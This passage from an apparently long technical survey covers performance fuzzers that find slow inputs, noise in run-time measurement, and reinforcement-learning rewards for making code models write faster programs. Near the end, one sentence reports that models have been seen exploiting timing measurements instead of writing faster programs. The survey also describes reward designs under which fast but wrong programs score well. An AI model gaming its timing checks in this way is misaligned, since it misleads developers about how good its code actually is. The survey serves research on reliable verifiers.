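| bzip2 decompression, 250-byte files | about 300 times | 24% |
| PHP hash table, 64 keys | 20 collisions | 8 collisions |
| 25 fixed regular expressions | 8% to 25% | not reported |

The result for simple quicksort, a fivefold slowdown, is about 84% of the theoretical worst case. On 64 items, n²/2 is about 2,000 and n log₂ n is about 400, so a fivefold slowdown is close to the largest possible for such a short list. On 100,000 items, the same formulas differ by a factor of about 3,000. A small slowdown found by a fuzzer can therefore indicate a serious failure at full size.

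In the hash table experiment, SlowFuzz started from an input that caused eight collisions and reached 20 out of a possible 64, or 31%, after about 40 hours on one processor. Sorting is probably easier because the running time rises gradually. A list that is slightly closer to being sorted takes slightly longer, so the fuzzer can build on small improvements. In a hash table, keys that nearly collide take no longer to process than keys that are far from colliding, so the fuzzer can't detect that it is close.

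The regular expressions came from web application firewalls, the kind of software that failed at Cloudflare. SlowFuzz kept each expression fixed and varied the text, and the worst slowdown was 25%. Petsios and colleagues don't report whether any of the 25 expressions could be slowed much further by other text, so the low figures could mean that the expressions were safe or that the search failed to find their worst inputs.

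SlowFuzz did better when it kept the text fixed and varied the expression. In 100 sessions it produced 6,201 valid expressions that slowed the engine down, and a separate analyser classified 78 of them as exponential. But fewer than half of the sessions produced any of those 78.

### A record for every program location

Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues (2018) argued in *PerfFuzz* that a single total is too crude a score. A search that accepts only increases in the total can get stuck at a local maximum, an input whose total falls with every small change, even though other inputs have far higher totals.

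Their example is a program that counts how often each word occurs in a text and stores the words in a hash table. Suppose a random change joins two words into one. The program now has fewer words to process, so it does less work in total and SlowFuzz discards the text. But the joined word happens to land in the same bucket as another word, which makes the program step through a bucket's list for the first time. One collision adds almost no run time, but a text full of them makes the run time quadratic, and a search that discards the first collision may never find such a text.

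PerfFuzz keeps a separate record for each location k in the program, where a location is a jump from one block of code to another. It saves a new input x if, for at least one k,

count(x, k) > the highest count(y, k) for any earlier input y.

The joined word sets a new record for how many times the step through the list runs, so PerfFuzz keeps it despite the lower total. PerfFuzz compares exact counts, whereas AFL sorts counts into eight groups. It always picks inputs that hold a record and picks each other input with 1% probability. The word-counting program runs more than 6,000 times a second, so PerfFuzz can try over 20 million inputs in an hour.

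Lemieux and colleagues compared PerfFuzz with SlowFuzz on four widely used C libraries for images, compression and XML. They gave each tool six hours, repeated every run 20 times and limited inputs to 500 bytes. The worst inputs PerfFuzz found made the libraries execute 1.9 to 24.7 times as many jumps as the worst SlowFuzz found, and the most frequently executed code location ran 5 to 69 times as often. PerfFuzz did better even though SlowFuzz tried more inputs, in one case 17.7 times as many.

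The two tools also change inputs in different ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping separate records. A comparison with AFL comes closer, because PerfFuzz extends AFL and makes the same kinds of changes. After six hours, the busiest location PerfFuzz found ran at least twice as often as the busiest one AFL found in all four libraries.

In another test, the researchers matched text of up to 60 bytes against a regular expression for web addresses. PerfFuzz found inputs for which the work of matching grew quadratically with length, while for SlowFuzz's inputs it grew only slightly faster than linearly. Judged by SlowFuzz's results alone, the expression would have seemed nearly harmless.

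### Patterns that extend to any size

SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz change inputs byte by byte, so the search gets harder as inputs get longer. To produce a sorted list of 1,000 items by random changes, a fuzzer has to get all 1,000 into place. In *Singularity*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by searching for a pattern instead of changing individual bytes. They observed that worst-case inputs are usually regular enough for a very short program to produce them.

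In Singularity, a pattern consists of a starting value and a rule that makes the input larger. For example, if quicksort picks the middle item as its pivot, its worst case is a list whose middle item is always the smallest of those still to be sorted. A rule can build such a list by adding larger and larger numbers at both ends, and the same short rule can produce a list of ten items or a million.

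Singularity starts with a population of random patterns. In each generation it picks patterns that score well, swaps parts between them or replaces a part at random, and scores the results. Apart from a small penalty for large constants, the score of a pattern is

M × e^(−(s/μ)⁴),

where M is the highest cost of any input that the pattern produces up to a size cap, s is the length of the pattern's own code, and μ is a setting that limits this length. A pattern half as long as μ loses 6% of its score, and one twice as long as μ loses practically all of it. This keeps the patterns short.

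Wei and colleagues ran Singularity on 17 textbook algorithms for three hours each, and it found the known worst-case growth for 16. They also compared it with SlowFuzz on the programs from the SlowFuzz study, raising the input size in steps from 64 to 2,048 bytes. The two tools did about equally well on half of the programs, but Singularity's overall lead grew with input size. Wei and colleagues left out bzip2, where SlowFuzz had found one of its most dramatic flaws, because the slowdown depends on a few particular bytes in the file and not on a pattern. Singularity would therefore be the wrong tool for finding that flaw.

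Singularity also found five previously unknown performance bugs in three popular Java libraries, and the developers confirmed all five. One was in a program that computes the maximum flow through a network. On a network of n nodes, the program should take at most about n³ steps, but Singularity found inputs on which the number of steps grew as n⁵. With 100 nodes, that is up to 10,000 times as many steps. The researchers could recognise these as bugs only because they knew how fast each program was supposed to be. The developers of one library responded by documenting that two of its operations take quadratic time.

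### Testing thousands of methods separately

A fuzzer needs a harness, which is code that turns the fuzzer's bytes into the kind of data a program accepts and then calls the program. For the fuzzers described so far, a person has to write at least part of the harness. In *HotFuzz*, Blair, Mambretti and colleagues (2020) wanted to test about 400,000 methods (the named pieces of code that make up a Java program), which would have meant writing a harness for each one by hand.

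HotFuzz automatically builds test inputs for Java methods. It creates objects of the types a method accepts, starting from either empty or small random values, then mutates and combines them in search of longer run times. It spends up to 60 seconds on each method and flags the method if a call takes more than ten seconds. It then repeats the call in an ordinary Java installation and drops the finding if the call takes less than five seconds there.

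Blair and colleagues used HotFuzz to find 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Java's standard library and 132 in the 100 most popular Java libraries. They also ran it on test programs from STAC, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA, and it detected 5 of the 36 programs with planted flaws.

The ten-second threshold probably causes HotFuzz to miss many ordinary scale-dependent failures. At 100 million steps a second, a quadratic method needs about 32,000 items to run for ten seconds. HotFuzz measures methods in a slower mode, but even at a fiftieth of that speed the method would need about 4,500 items, and HotFuzz starts with lists of at most about 256. Its findings therefore tend to be more extreme. For example, one text parser looped forever on a malformed 242-character document, which is a serious bug but unrelated to scale.

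IBM, Oracle and Google disagreed about whether another of HotFuzz's findings was a vulnerability. Adding two numbers could take more than an hour if they differed enormously in magnitude, because Java wrote out the larger one in full before adding. IBM gave the flaw an official vulnerability number, Oracle treated it as a lesser security issue, and Google said that it was not a vulnerability on Android. HotFuzz also flagged six standard methods that hung when given empty values. Oracle replied that five of them were internal and that no malicious input could reach them. Any fuzzer that tests methods separately has this weakness, because it can create situations that never arise in the whole program.

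*ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. It first scans the source code for loops, recursion and library calls that may be slower than they look. For example, a loop in Python's standard library replaces variable names in a string one at a time and copies the whole string after each replacement, so its run time is quadratic. For each suspicious function, ShadowProbe gathers the definitions that the function depends on, and the model writes a generator for inputs of adjustable size. ShadowProbe then measures how run time grows with input size instead of checking whether a run exceeds a fixed time limit. It reported 162 previously unknown flaws in five large projects, including Python and Java. Maintainers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41. The unconfirmed ones may still be real, so these figures don't give the tool's precision.

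### Memory as the guide

The same loop works for other resources if the fuzzer measures them. *MemLock* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures the greatest depth of nested function calls, since each call takes some memory until it finishes. It also measures the most memory that the program has requested and not yet returned at any one time.

One example in the MemLock paper is a function that calls itself once for each occurrence of a certain character. AFL puts four calls and five calls in the same group, so it discards an input that causes five if it already has one that causes four. Running out of memory usually takes tens of thousands of nested calls, far above the threshold for AFL's highest group. In another example, a program reads a number from an image file and requests that much memory without checking it. The program runs the same code whether the number is 100 or 10,000, so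 AFL doesn't distinguish the two inputs. In both cases, MemLock keeps the input that uses more memory.

Wen and colleagues tested seven fuzzers for 24 hours each on 14 programs with 34 known memory flaws. MemLock found 33 of the flaws, a variant of AFL found 28, AFL itself found 26, and PerfFuzz found 20. Searching for long run times, as PerfFuzz does, was therefore worse at finding memory flaws than AFL's ordinary coverage guidance. A verifier that has to catch both slow runs and memory flaws needs a search for each. MemLock also led to 15 new entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

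MemLock did less well on memory leaks. The researchers counted crashes due to leaks in three programs, and in each of them at least one other fuzzer found more. This is probably because they detected leaks with a separate checker, which looks for memory that the program has failed to return. Such a checker can report a leak of a few bytes after one short run, so pushing memory use higher brings little benefit. A verifier can therefore use one to catch some failures caused by accumulated memory use without a long run. But the checker misses data that a program keeps deliberately and never deletes, like the packet records that filled Bro's memory.

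### Slow conditions written by a language model

In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a language model and a fuzzer. They argue that a model can often tell what makes a piece of code slow, such as a reverse-ordered list passed to a sorting function. Working out which input to the whole program would produce that list is much harder, because the model has to trace the data back through all the code in between.

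The WEDGE system starts from a correct program and its existing tests. It picks two tests that look similar but differ greatly in how many instructions they execute, and shows a language model how often each line ran in both. The model describes conditions under which the program would be slow, first in words and then as checks that it inserts into the code. A coverage-guided fuzzer then searches for inputs that meet these conditions. Each check adds a branch to the program, so an input that satisfies it reaches new code and the fuzzer keeps it. The model also writes the code that mutates inputs, so that most of them keep to the required format.

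One contest problem gives three numbers, a, b and c, and asks whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. One program loops over up to 10,000 values of x and, for each, up to 10,000 values of y, or 100 million pairs in total, and stops if it finds a solution. Every input is three numbers, so making the input longer can't make the test more demanding. The model's conditions specify how the three numbers must relate for both loops to run to the end.

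Yang and colleagues compared WEDGE with two test-generation methods that mostly enlarge the input, on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 problems. The first was the EvalPerf method of Liu and colleagues, which raises the scale of a generator until a solution hits a limit. Yang and colleagues ran it once with the slowest solution to each problem and once with a random one. In the second, a language model wrote a generator directly from the problem statement. The slowdowns in the table are relative to the tests that came with the problems.

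| Tests | Mean instructions (millions) | Median instructions (millions) | Slowest tests for | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 596 | 75 | 59% of programs | 363 times | 1.65 times |
| Generator from the problem statement | 387 | 60 | 15% | 275 times | 1.52 times |
| EvalPerf, slowest solution | 323 | 44 | 12% | 146 times | 1.63 times |
| EvalPerf, random solution | 321 | 45 | 14% | 166 times | 1.54 times |

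WEDGE clearly leads in the means, but the median slowdowns are nearly the same. The targeted search added little for a typical program, and a minority of programs account for the large differences. This is plausible because people had submitted these programs to contests with time limits, so many of them probably have no very bad case. WEDGE's advantage roughly doubled on problems with inputs below one kilobyte, where there is little room to enlarge the input.

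A modern processor executes even WEDGE's mean of 596 million instructions in well under a second, so these tests, too, are more useful for comparing programs than for rejecting them. Yang and colleagues released them as a benchmark called PerfForge and used it to measure three models that other researchers had trained to speed up code. One model reduced the instruction count by at least 10% for 4.4% of programs when measured on the original tests, and for 30.4% when measured on PerfForge.

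WEDGE's improvement came from both the checks it inserts and its knowledge of the input format, but the format knowledge mattered more. Removing the checks lowered the mean from 596 to 402 million instructions. Keeping the checks but replacing the format-aware mutations with the fuzzer's ordinary ones lowered it to 154 million, about the same as for the unmodified fuzzer. On a typical program, the unmodified fuzzer's most demanding inputs took about as many instructions as the original tests.

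WEDGE spent an hour fuzzing each program, which takes too much compute to repeat for every attempt during training. At Beam's rate of about 41 attempts a second, fuzzing each one for an hour would have kept about 148,000 fuzzers running at all times. A developer could fuzz a few known solutions in advance and reuse the inputs, but a new solution may have a different worst case, as Crosby and Wallach found with the two versions of Perl.

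### What an unsuccessful search shows

A successful search leaves behind an input that anyone can run again. After HotFuzz found the document that made the parser loop forever, the developers fixed the parser and added the document to their test suite. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. If W(n) is the worst-case cost at size n and S is the set of inputs of that size that the fuzzer tried, then

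the highest cost in S ≤ W(n).

Fuzzing gives a lower bound on W(n) but doesn't show how much higher W(n) might be. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ different inputs of 64 bytes, so even a trillion attempts cover almost none of them. To show that no input makes the program do too much work, someone has to reason about the code. Some tools, such as Badger, combine fuzzing with symbolic execution, which analyzes the code to find inputs that would lead down a given path.

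A search can find much slower inputs after a long stretch without progress. During the first hour of SlowFuzz's run on bzip2, every file took about 0.0006 seconds to decompress, so a researcher with a one-hour budget would have reported no problem. Six minutes later, SlowFuzz had found a file that took 0.10 seconds, and it eventually found one that took about 0.2 seconds.

The size cap can also hide a flaw. With PerfFuzz's limit of 500 bytes, a program that takes n² steps on an input of n bytes needs at most 250,000 steps, or 2.5 milliseconds at 100 million steps a second. Singularity failed on two of the ten programs that Wei and colleagues chose from the STAC collection. On one, it scored its patterns on one-kilobyte inputs, although the planted flaw allowed for inputs of up to 400 kilobytes. A higher cap would have made every run slower. Slow runs were already the problem with the other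 program, where one run on a one-kilobyte input could take more than three minutes, so at most about 60 such runs fit in three hours.

A fuzzer also can't find a flaw in code that its harness never runs. HotFuzz managed to call only about 30% of the methods it was given, and its output didn't distinguish the rest from safe methods. Singularity missed one of the 17 textbook algorithms because its building blocks for graphs could not express the worst case. Input formats cause similar trouble. Of the regular expressions that SlowFuzz generated, 81% were invalid. *SAFFRON*, by Le, Pasareanu and colleagues, addresses this by generating inputs from a grammar, a set of rules that describes the format, and using a rule more often once it has helped to produce inputs that use a lot of resources. It also adjusts the grammar when the program accepts inputs that the rules don't allow.

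How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how often the fuzzer finds flaws that are really there. If a share p of programs has a flaw and the fuzzer finds a share r of the flaws, with no false alarms, the chance that a program has a flaw after the fuzzer found nothing is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose one program in five has a flaw. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw falls from 20% to 0.7% at MemLock's detection rate of 33 out of 34 flaws, but only to 18% at HotFuzz's rate of 5 out of 36. Both rates come from known or planted flaws. Undiscovered flaws may well be harder to find, so both percentages are probably too low.

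## Measuring run time and using it as a reward

Once a test suite contains an input that makes a program slow, the verifier still has to measure the run time and turn it into a verdict or a score. A slow program can pass because measurements vary from run to run, or because a generous time limit accepts programs with very different run times. A badly designed reward can also favour fast programs that give wrong answers.

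### Wall-clock time

The most direct measure is wall-clock time, the time between the start and end of a run. It includes everything a user would have to wait for, but it also depends on what else the machine is doing. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs. The true speed-up was 1, but the average measured speed-up was 1.12, and for the top 5% of pairs it was 1.91. In their experiments, they counted a program as improved if it saved at least 10% of the run time. A speed-up of 1.12 saves almost 11%, so an identical program with the average result would count as an improvement.

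To remove the noise, Shypula and colleagues ran their programs in gem5, a simulator that imitates a processor in detail and gives the same run time on every run. *ECO* (2025), a later method for speeding up code, also uses gem5. But simulation is slow. Shypula and colleagues needed more than 42.8 million simulated runs to label their data, and they left out tests that took over two minutes in the simulator, which are the tests most likely to expose a scale-dependent failure.

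Another remedy is to time each program repeatedly and apply a statistical test. *SWE-Perf* (2025), a benchmark of speed improvements to real software projects, credits a change only with the smallest gain that is statistically significant. Repeated timing is practical in a benchmark, but it multiplies the computation needed for training, which involves far more programs.

Noise of this size can't hide a severe failure on a large input. A quadratic program can be thousands of times slower than an n log n one, while the largest error above is only about a factor of two. Noise is a problem mainly when the tests are short.

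### Instruction counts and memory

Counting the instructions a program executes avoids most of the noise, which is why SlowFuzz did better with instruction counts than with run times. But the count leaves out how long each instruction takes. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers the processor already holds. A program also executes almost no instructions while it waits for a disk or a network, so one that makes a thousand slow network requests, one after another, would have a low instruction count despite its long run time.

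Peak memory, the most memory a program holds at any moment, is the usual measure for memory limits. It misses how long the program holds that memory. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, therefore also measure the integral of memory over time,

∫ m(t) dt,

where m(t) is the memory in use at time t. A program that holds 500 megabytes for one second scores 500 megabyte-seconds. One that holds 100 megabytes for ten seconds scores 1,000, although its peak is only a fifth as high. Neither number reveals a slow leak in a one-second test.

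### Time limits

A time limit reduces the measurement to a yes or a no. In their experiments on code rewards, Li and colleagues set the limit for each problem from the run time of a reference solution. The limit is three times the reference time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. The rule sounds strict until one works out what it allows:

| Reference solution takes | Limit | Slowdown that still passes |
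|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 10 seconds | 500 times |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 10 times |
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 times |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.5 times |

Solutions to contest problems usually finish their accompanying tests in a fraction of a second, so the ten-second minimum will nearly always apply. A quadratic program then needs about 32,000 items to exceed the limit, as with HotFuzz's ten-second threshold. Li and colleagues set the minimum to avoid stopping correct but slow programs too early. As a result, a program 500 times slower than the reference can receive the same reward as the reference.

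When a slow program does exceed the limit, partial credit can rank it above a better attempt. In one problem from the same paper, a program must compute, for every number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One of the model's programs divided enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before it timed out. Another was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training therefore pushed the model towards the slow program and away from the other, which was easier to repair.

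### Tests long enough to time

The obvious improvement is to give correct programs a higher reward the faster they run. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, tried this first on Python programs with the original CodeContests tests. They measured how often a model's attempt was correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions to the same problem. This rate was 18.0% with an ordinary correctness reward and at best 18.9% with the speed reward.

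The main reason was the length of the tests. Correct human solutions took 0.088 seconds on the original tests on average, and even the slowest 1% of runs began at only 0.463 seconds. Chambon and colleagues describe a measured time as

measured time = true time × (1 + a) + b,

where a stands for slowdowns that grow with the work, such as a generally busy processor, and b for delays that do not, such as waiting for the operating system to start the program. They found a fixed shift of about 53 milliseconds between two states of their own timing service. That is 60% of an average original test but about 1% of a test that takes four seconds. In a simulation with many short tests, they compared two programs, one 20% slower than the other. With random delays of around 100 milliseconds, a time limit picked out the faster program only about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, even though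 they chose the best possible limit afterwards.

So they built a new collection, DMC-Optim, with much larger tests. A language model wrote input generators, as in HardTestGen, and the expected outputs were those that human solutions agreed on. They kept 2,723 of the 12,275 original problems and generated 430,215 additional tests for correctness and 352,740 with large inputs for speed. They kept the two kinds of test separate so that a correct program that times out on a speed test still counts as correct. On the new speed tests, the slowest 1% of runs by human solutions took at least 3.710 seconds.

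A problem is useful for training only if its tests separate correct solutions by speed. Chambon and colleagues required the run times of correct human solutions to vary by at least about 30% of their typical value. At most 3.8% of problems met this standard with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the new ones. The final collection has 1,302 such problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. For the rest, either all the accepted human solutions are about equally fast or the generated inputs miss the slow cases, and the measurements don't show which.

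Even long tests gave unreliable timings when the machine was busy. The simplest arrangement is to run the generated code on the machines that train the model. When the researchers re-timed unchanged code there on the same tests, its rank among the human solutions shifted by 41.2 percentage points on average, enough to move a program from the top fifth to the slower half. They then moved the timing to a separate group of machines, isolated each run, and corrected for periods when the whole service was faster or slower. After that, a program's rank varied by about three points between measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

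### Three places where speed can enter

A verifier can account for speed when selecting tests, for example by keeping only speed tests that human solutions finish in under two seconds on average and running them with a matching time limit. It can instead impose limits during the run, either a fixed number of seconds or a limit for each test based on how long human solutions took. It can also let the tests finish and rank the program's time on each one against the human times. Chambon and colleagues, for example, averaged these ranks over all the tests and rewarded a correct program if its average was within the top 30%.

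They tried many settings of each kind on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows a selection, with results after 10,000 training steps unless otherwise noted.

| How speed enters the reward | Correct (%) | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 |
| Not at all, with the new tests of both kinds | 46.9 | 20.6 |
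| Choice of tests: under 0.1 seconds | 46.7 | 20.2 |
| Choice of tests: under 2 seconds | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Limit during the run: 2 seconds | 46.6 | 22.1 |
| Limit during the run: 0.5 seconds | 47.3 | 29.4 |
| Limit during the run: set by the fastest 30% of humans on each test (5,000 steps) | 31.0 | 19.4 |
| Ranking afterwards: top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 |

With a suitable setting, each of the three approaches reached about 30%, so the setting matters more than the choice of approach. Keeping only tests under 0.1 seconds removed almost all of the benefit. A two-second limit, which is typical of programming contests, helped very little. Training with a ten-second limit on the new correctness tests gave 19.8%, no better than ordinary training on the same tests. A rule with a ten-second minimum, like the one Li and colleagues used, probably leaves speed out of the reward almost completely.

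Time limits can also be too strict. When the fastest human solutions set the limit for each test, so few attempts earned a reward that the model could learn nothing from most groups of attempts, and the researchers stopped these runs halfway. At that point, a model trained with these limits solved 31.0% of the problems, compared with 40.9% for a model trained with the top-30% ranking.

### Why correctness has to come first

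A program that immediately prints an arbitrary answer runs faster than one that works the answer out, so rewarding speed by itself can reward wrong programs. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, the model ended up solving no problems. Adding a speed score to a correctness score did less damage, but only 35.8% of attempts were correct, compared with 46.2% when a program had to be correct before its speed counted.

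The simplest reward worked best. It gave 1 to a program that was both correct and fast enough, and −1 to everything else. In most settings this did not discourage correct programs, even though a correct but slow program scored no better than a wrong one. Rewards that scored the speed of correct programs more finely did worse. With one version, 24.3% of attempts were in the faster half, compared with 31.3% with the simplest reward. The researchers think the finer scores let more timing noise into training, because two equally fast programs rarely get exactly the same time.

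The all-or-nothing reward can still turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and equally fast, just below the required speed, but one passes because of a lucky measurement. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the lucky program an advantage of 3.9. If half the attempts had really been fast enough, each of those would have had an advantage of only 1. Chambon and colleagues left out the division, which reduces the lucky program's advantage to 1.9. They also used more attempts per problem and larger batches, so a single bad measurement counted for less.

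### Results for larger models

The same approach worked for two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Meta's CWM 32B. Each row below gives the percentage of attempts that were correct, and the percentage that were also as fast as the top 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions.

| Model and reward | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
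| Qwen 7B, new tests, correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 7B, new tests, top-30% ranking | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 32B, original tests | 54.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 32B, new tests, correctness only | 60.0 | 28.7 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 32B, new tests, top-30% ranking | 55.7 | 39.6 | 24.2 | 8.5 |
| CWM 32B, original tests | 69.8 | 30.7 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| CWM 32B, new tests, correctness only | 71.5 | 35.6 | 17.1 | 4.7 |
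| CWM 32B, new tests, top-30% ranking | 70.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 | 9.8 |

The gains in speed are far larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which was about 1.4 points for the top-50% column. Chambon and colleagues say that their method preserves correctness, which is true relative to training on the original tests. But Qwen 32B's correctness was 4.3 points lower than with correctness training on the same new tests. A more graded version of the ranking reward avoided most of that loss (59.3% correct) and lost only two points in the top-50% column.

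On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, typical programs from the speed-trained CWM were faster than those from the ordinary version in 82.9% of comparisons. The share of correct attempts fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, with most of the loss on hard problems. LiveCodeBench's tests are so short that the researchers removed the time limit when counting correct attempts, so slow programs were not penalized.

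The large tests made training take about 25% longer, and ranking the results added less than 5%. This takes much less time than fuzzing every attempt because all attempts at a problem use the same inputs.

### Two other rewards for speed

*Afterburner* gives a model an existing program along with its measured run time or memory use, asks for a better version, and repeats this for several rounds. The reward adds a score for the answer's format, a score for correctness and a score for efficiency. The correctness score depends on both versions. It is 1 if the new program passes and the old one failed, 0.5 if both pass, −0.5 if both fail and −1 if only the old one passed. When the aim is speed, the efficiency score is roughly

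tanh((old time − new time) / old time),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

The published formula awards the efficiency score whether or not the program is correct, so with equal weights a wrong program can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the old program fails its tests after one second. A new program that also fails, but almost instantly, gets −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, while one that passes every test but takes two seconds gets 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

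The formula also gives large speed-ups nearly the same score. A tenfold speed-up scores 0.72 and a thousandfold one 0.76. So replacing a quadratic method with an n log n one scores little higher than a good but ordinary improvement, however large the test.

Du and colleagues applied this to Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, and compared its programs with human solutions to 300 problems. After training, the share of programs that failed fell from 72% to 38%, and the share faster than every human solution rose from 0.67% to 8.00%. But the share slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% (one program) to 7.33% (22 programs). Solving more problems doesn't explain this increase, because the share also rose among programs that passed the tests, from about 1% to 12%. The share of all programs that used more peak memory than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 10.33%.

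For each of the larger models in the comparison, at most 1% of programs were slower than every human solution. Du and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider exploration that also produced the fastest programs. The additive reward may have contributed, since a very slow program that turns a failure into a pass still scores about 0, well above a slow program that fails. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

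Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, keep correct and incorrect programs strictly apart. A failed program gets between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far it got: producing no usable code, failing to compile, crashing, or running and giving a wrong answer. Every correct program gets at least 0.15. Above that, the reward depends mainly on how much of the gap between a simple baseline and an expert's program it closes:

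(baseline time − new time) / (baseline time − expert time), limited to between 0 and 1.

If the baseline takes ten seconds and the expert's program takes two, a program that takes four seconds closes 75% of the gap. It also gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline, and it would get another 0.10 for matching the expert. Scoring by the share of the gap closed makes tasks comparable even if one takes milliseconds and another takes minutes.

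Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 tasks of different kinds.

| Reward | Correct (%) | Faster than baseline (%) | As fast as the expert (%) | Average share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Run time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.7 | 24.7 |
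| Full RLPF reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 38.6 |

The model trained with a correctness-only reward and the one rewarded for run time solved similar numbers of tasks, but 36.6% of the former's correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% of the latter's. When Jing and colleagues replaced the expert's times with those of programs by GPT-5.4, the average share of the gap closed was 36.5%, so the method may also work where nobody has written an expert solution.

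The improvement carried over only weakly to EffiBench-X, a benchmark the model had not trained on. On problems that both versions solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster on average and won 57.9% of the comparisons. Jing and colleagues call this gain modest and do not establish that it is statistically significant.

### Faster code or better algorithms

Rewards for speed clearly teach models to write programs that run faster on the tests, but better algorithms account for a smaller part of the gain. Chambon and colleagues compared CWM trained with the speed reward to CWM trained in the ordinary way, using each model's fastest correct program out of 20 attempts. Of the 224 comparisons with a clear difference, the speed-trained model won 200. A language model could classify the reason for 174 pairs. In 47% of these, the speed-trained model won by reading input and writing output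 more efficiently. In another 34%, the difference came from changes that save a constant factor, such as avoiding temporary copies of data.

In 13% of the classified pairs, the speed-trained model's program was in a better complexity class than the ordinary model's, so its run time grew more slowly with input size. The fastest human submissions beat the ordinary model in this way in 22% of cases. The ordinary model often uses a good algorithm already, so it is fairer to judge the 13% against 22% than against 100%. In direct comparisons, humans had the better complexity class in 16% of cases and the speed-trained model had it in 7%.

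The ranking reward may explain why so much of the gain came from input handling. The median speed test in the training set contains 928 characters of input and output combined. If each number takes six characters, that is room for about 150 numbers. A quadratic program needs 22,500 steps for 150 items, or about a fifth of a millisecond at 100 million steps a second. On a test like this, reading the input affects run time far more than the choice of algorithm does.

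The top-30% reward averages a program's ranks over all the tests, weighting each equally. For example, a quadratic program that reads its input very efficiently might face 122 tests, about the average number per problem, and rank in the 20th percentile on 115 small ones and the 95th on seven large ones, where lower is faster. Its average would be about 24, so it would earn the full reward despite being slower than nearly all other programs on the large inputs. A reward based on the worst rank, or only on the largest inputs, would reject this program but would depend more on a few noisy measurements.

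The *RLPF* tests show a similar pattern in a family of tasks that involve looking up values in sorted intervals. The trained model solved all 19 tasks and beat the baseline on 18, but on average it closed only about 1% of the gap to the expert's programs. The reward for beating the baseline is the same whether the program is 1% faster or ten times as fast, and small speedups were evidently easier to find than the expert's approach. On other task families, a single good choice was enough to match the expert, and the model did so almost every time.

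Developers have also seen models exploit timing measurements instead of writing faster programs. But even a perfectly precise measurement that hasn't been manipulated gives the run time only for the inputs tested. A program that takes one second on 10,000 items will take about ten seconds on 100,000 if its run time grows linearly with input size, and about 100 seconds if it grows quadratically. A verifier has to time the program at more than one size to tell which.

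## Inferring growth from runs at several input sizes

A checker can use short runs to estimate how a program's running time grows with input size, and reject the program without waiting for it to stall. Suppose a program takes 0.01 seconds on 1,000 items and one second on 10,000. Ten times the input took a hundred times as long, so the running time seems to grow quadratically. If the task allows inputs of up to 100,000 items and sets a two-second limit, the checker can fail the program based on these two runs.

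### Reading the exponent from a slope

Many programs roughly follow a power law, in which the cost at size n is

C(n) = a × nᵇ

for some constant a and exponent b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log C(n) = log a + b × log n.

If both axes of a chart are logarithmic, a power law is therefore a straight line with slope b. A linear program has a slope of 1 and a quadratic one has a slope of 2. An exponential program has no fixed slope, and its curve keeps getting steeper. From runs at two sizes, n₁ and n₂, the estimate is

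b = log(C(n₂)/C(n₁)) / log(n₂/n₁),

which is log 100 / log 10 = 2 in the example above. With more than two sizes, the checker fits the line that comes closest to all the points.

A running time of n log n doesn't quite follow a power law. Its slope on a log-log plot is 1 + 1/ln n, which is 1.14 at 1,000 items and 1.07 at a million, so the program looks slightly worse than linear.

### A separate curve for each piece of code

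*Empirical Computational Complexity* (Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson, 2007) presents trend-prof, a tool based on this idea. The user supplies inputs whose sizes span several orders of magnitude, along with the size of each. The tool counts how often each basic block (a stretch of code that always runs from start to end) is executed and fits a power law to each block's counts. Like instruction counts, these counts avoid timing noise.

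A separate curve for each block helps because a fast-growing block can be a negligible part of the total on small inputs. Suppose a quadratic block accounts for 1% of a program's steps and linear code accounts for the rest. On an input 100 times as large, the quadratic block accounts for about half. An ordinary profiler, which reports where one run spent its time, would rank the block near the bottom on the small input.

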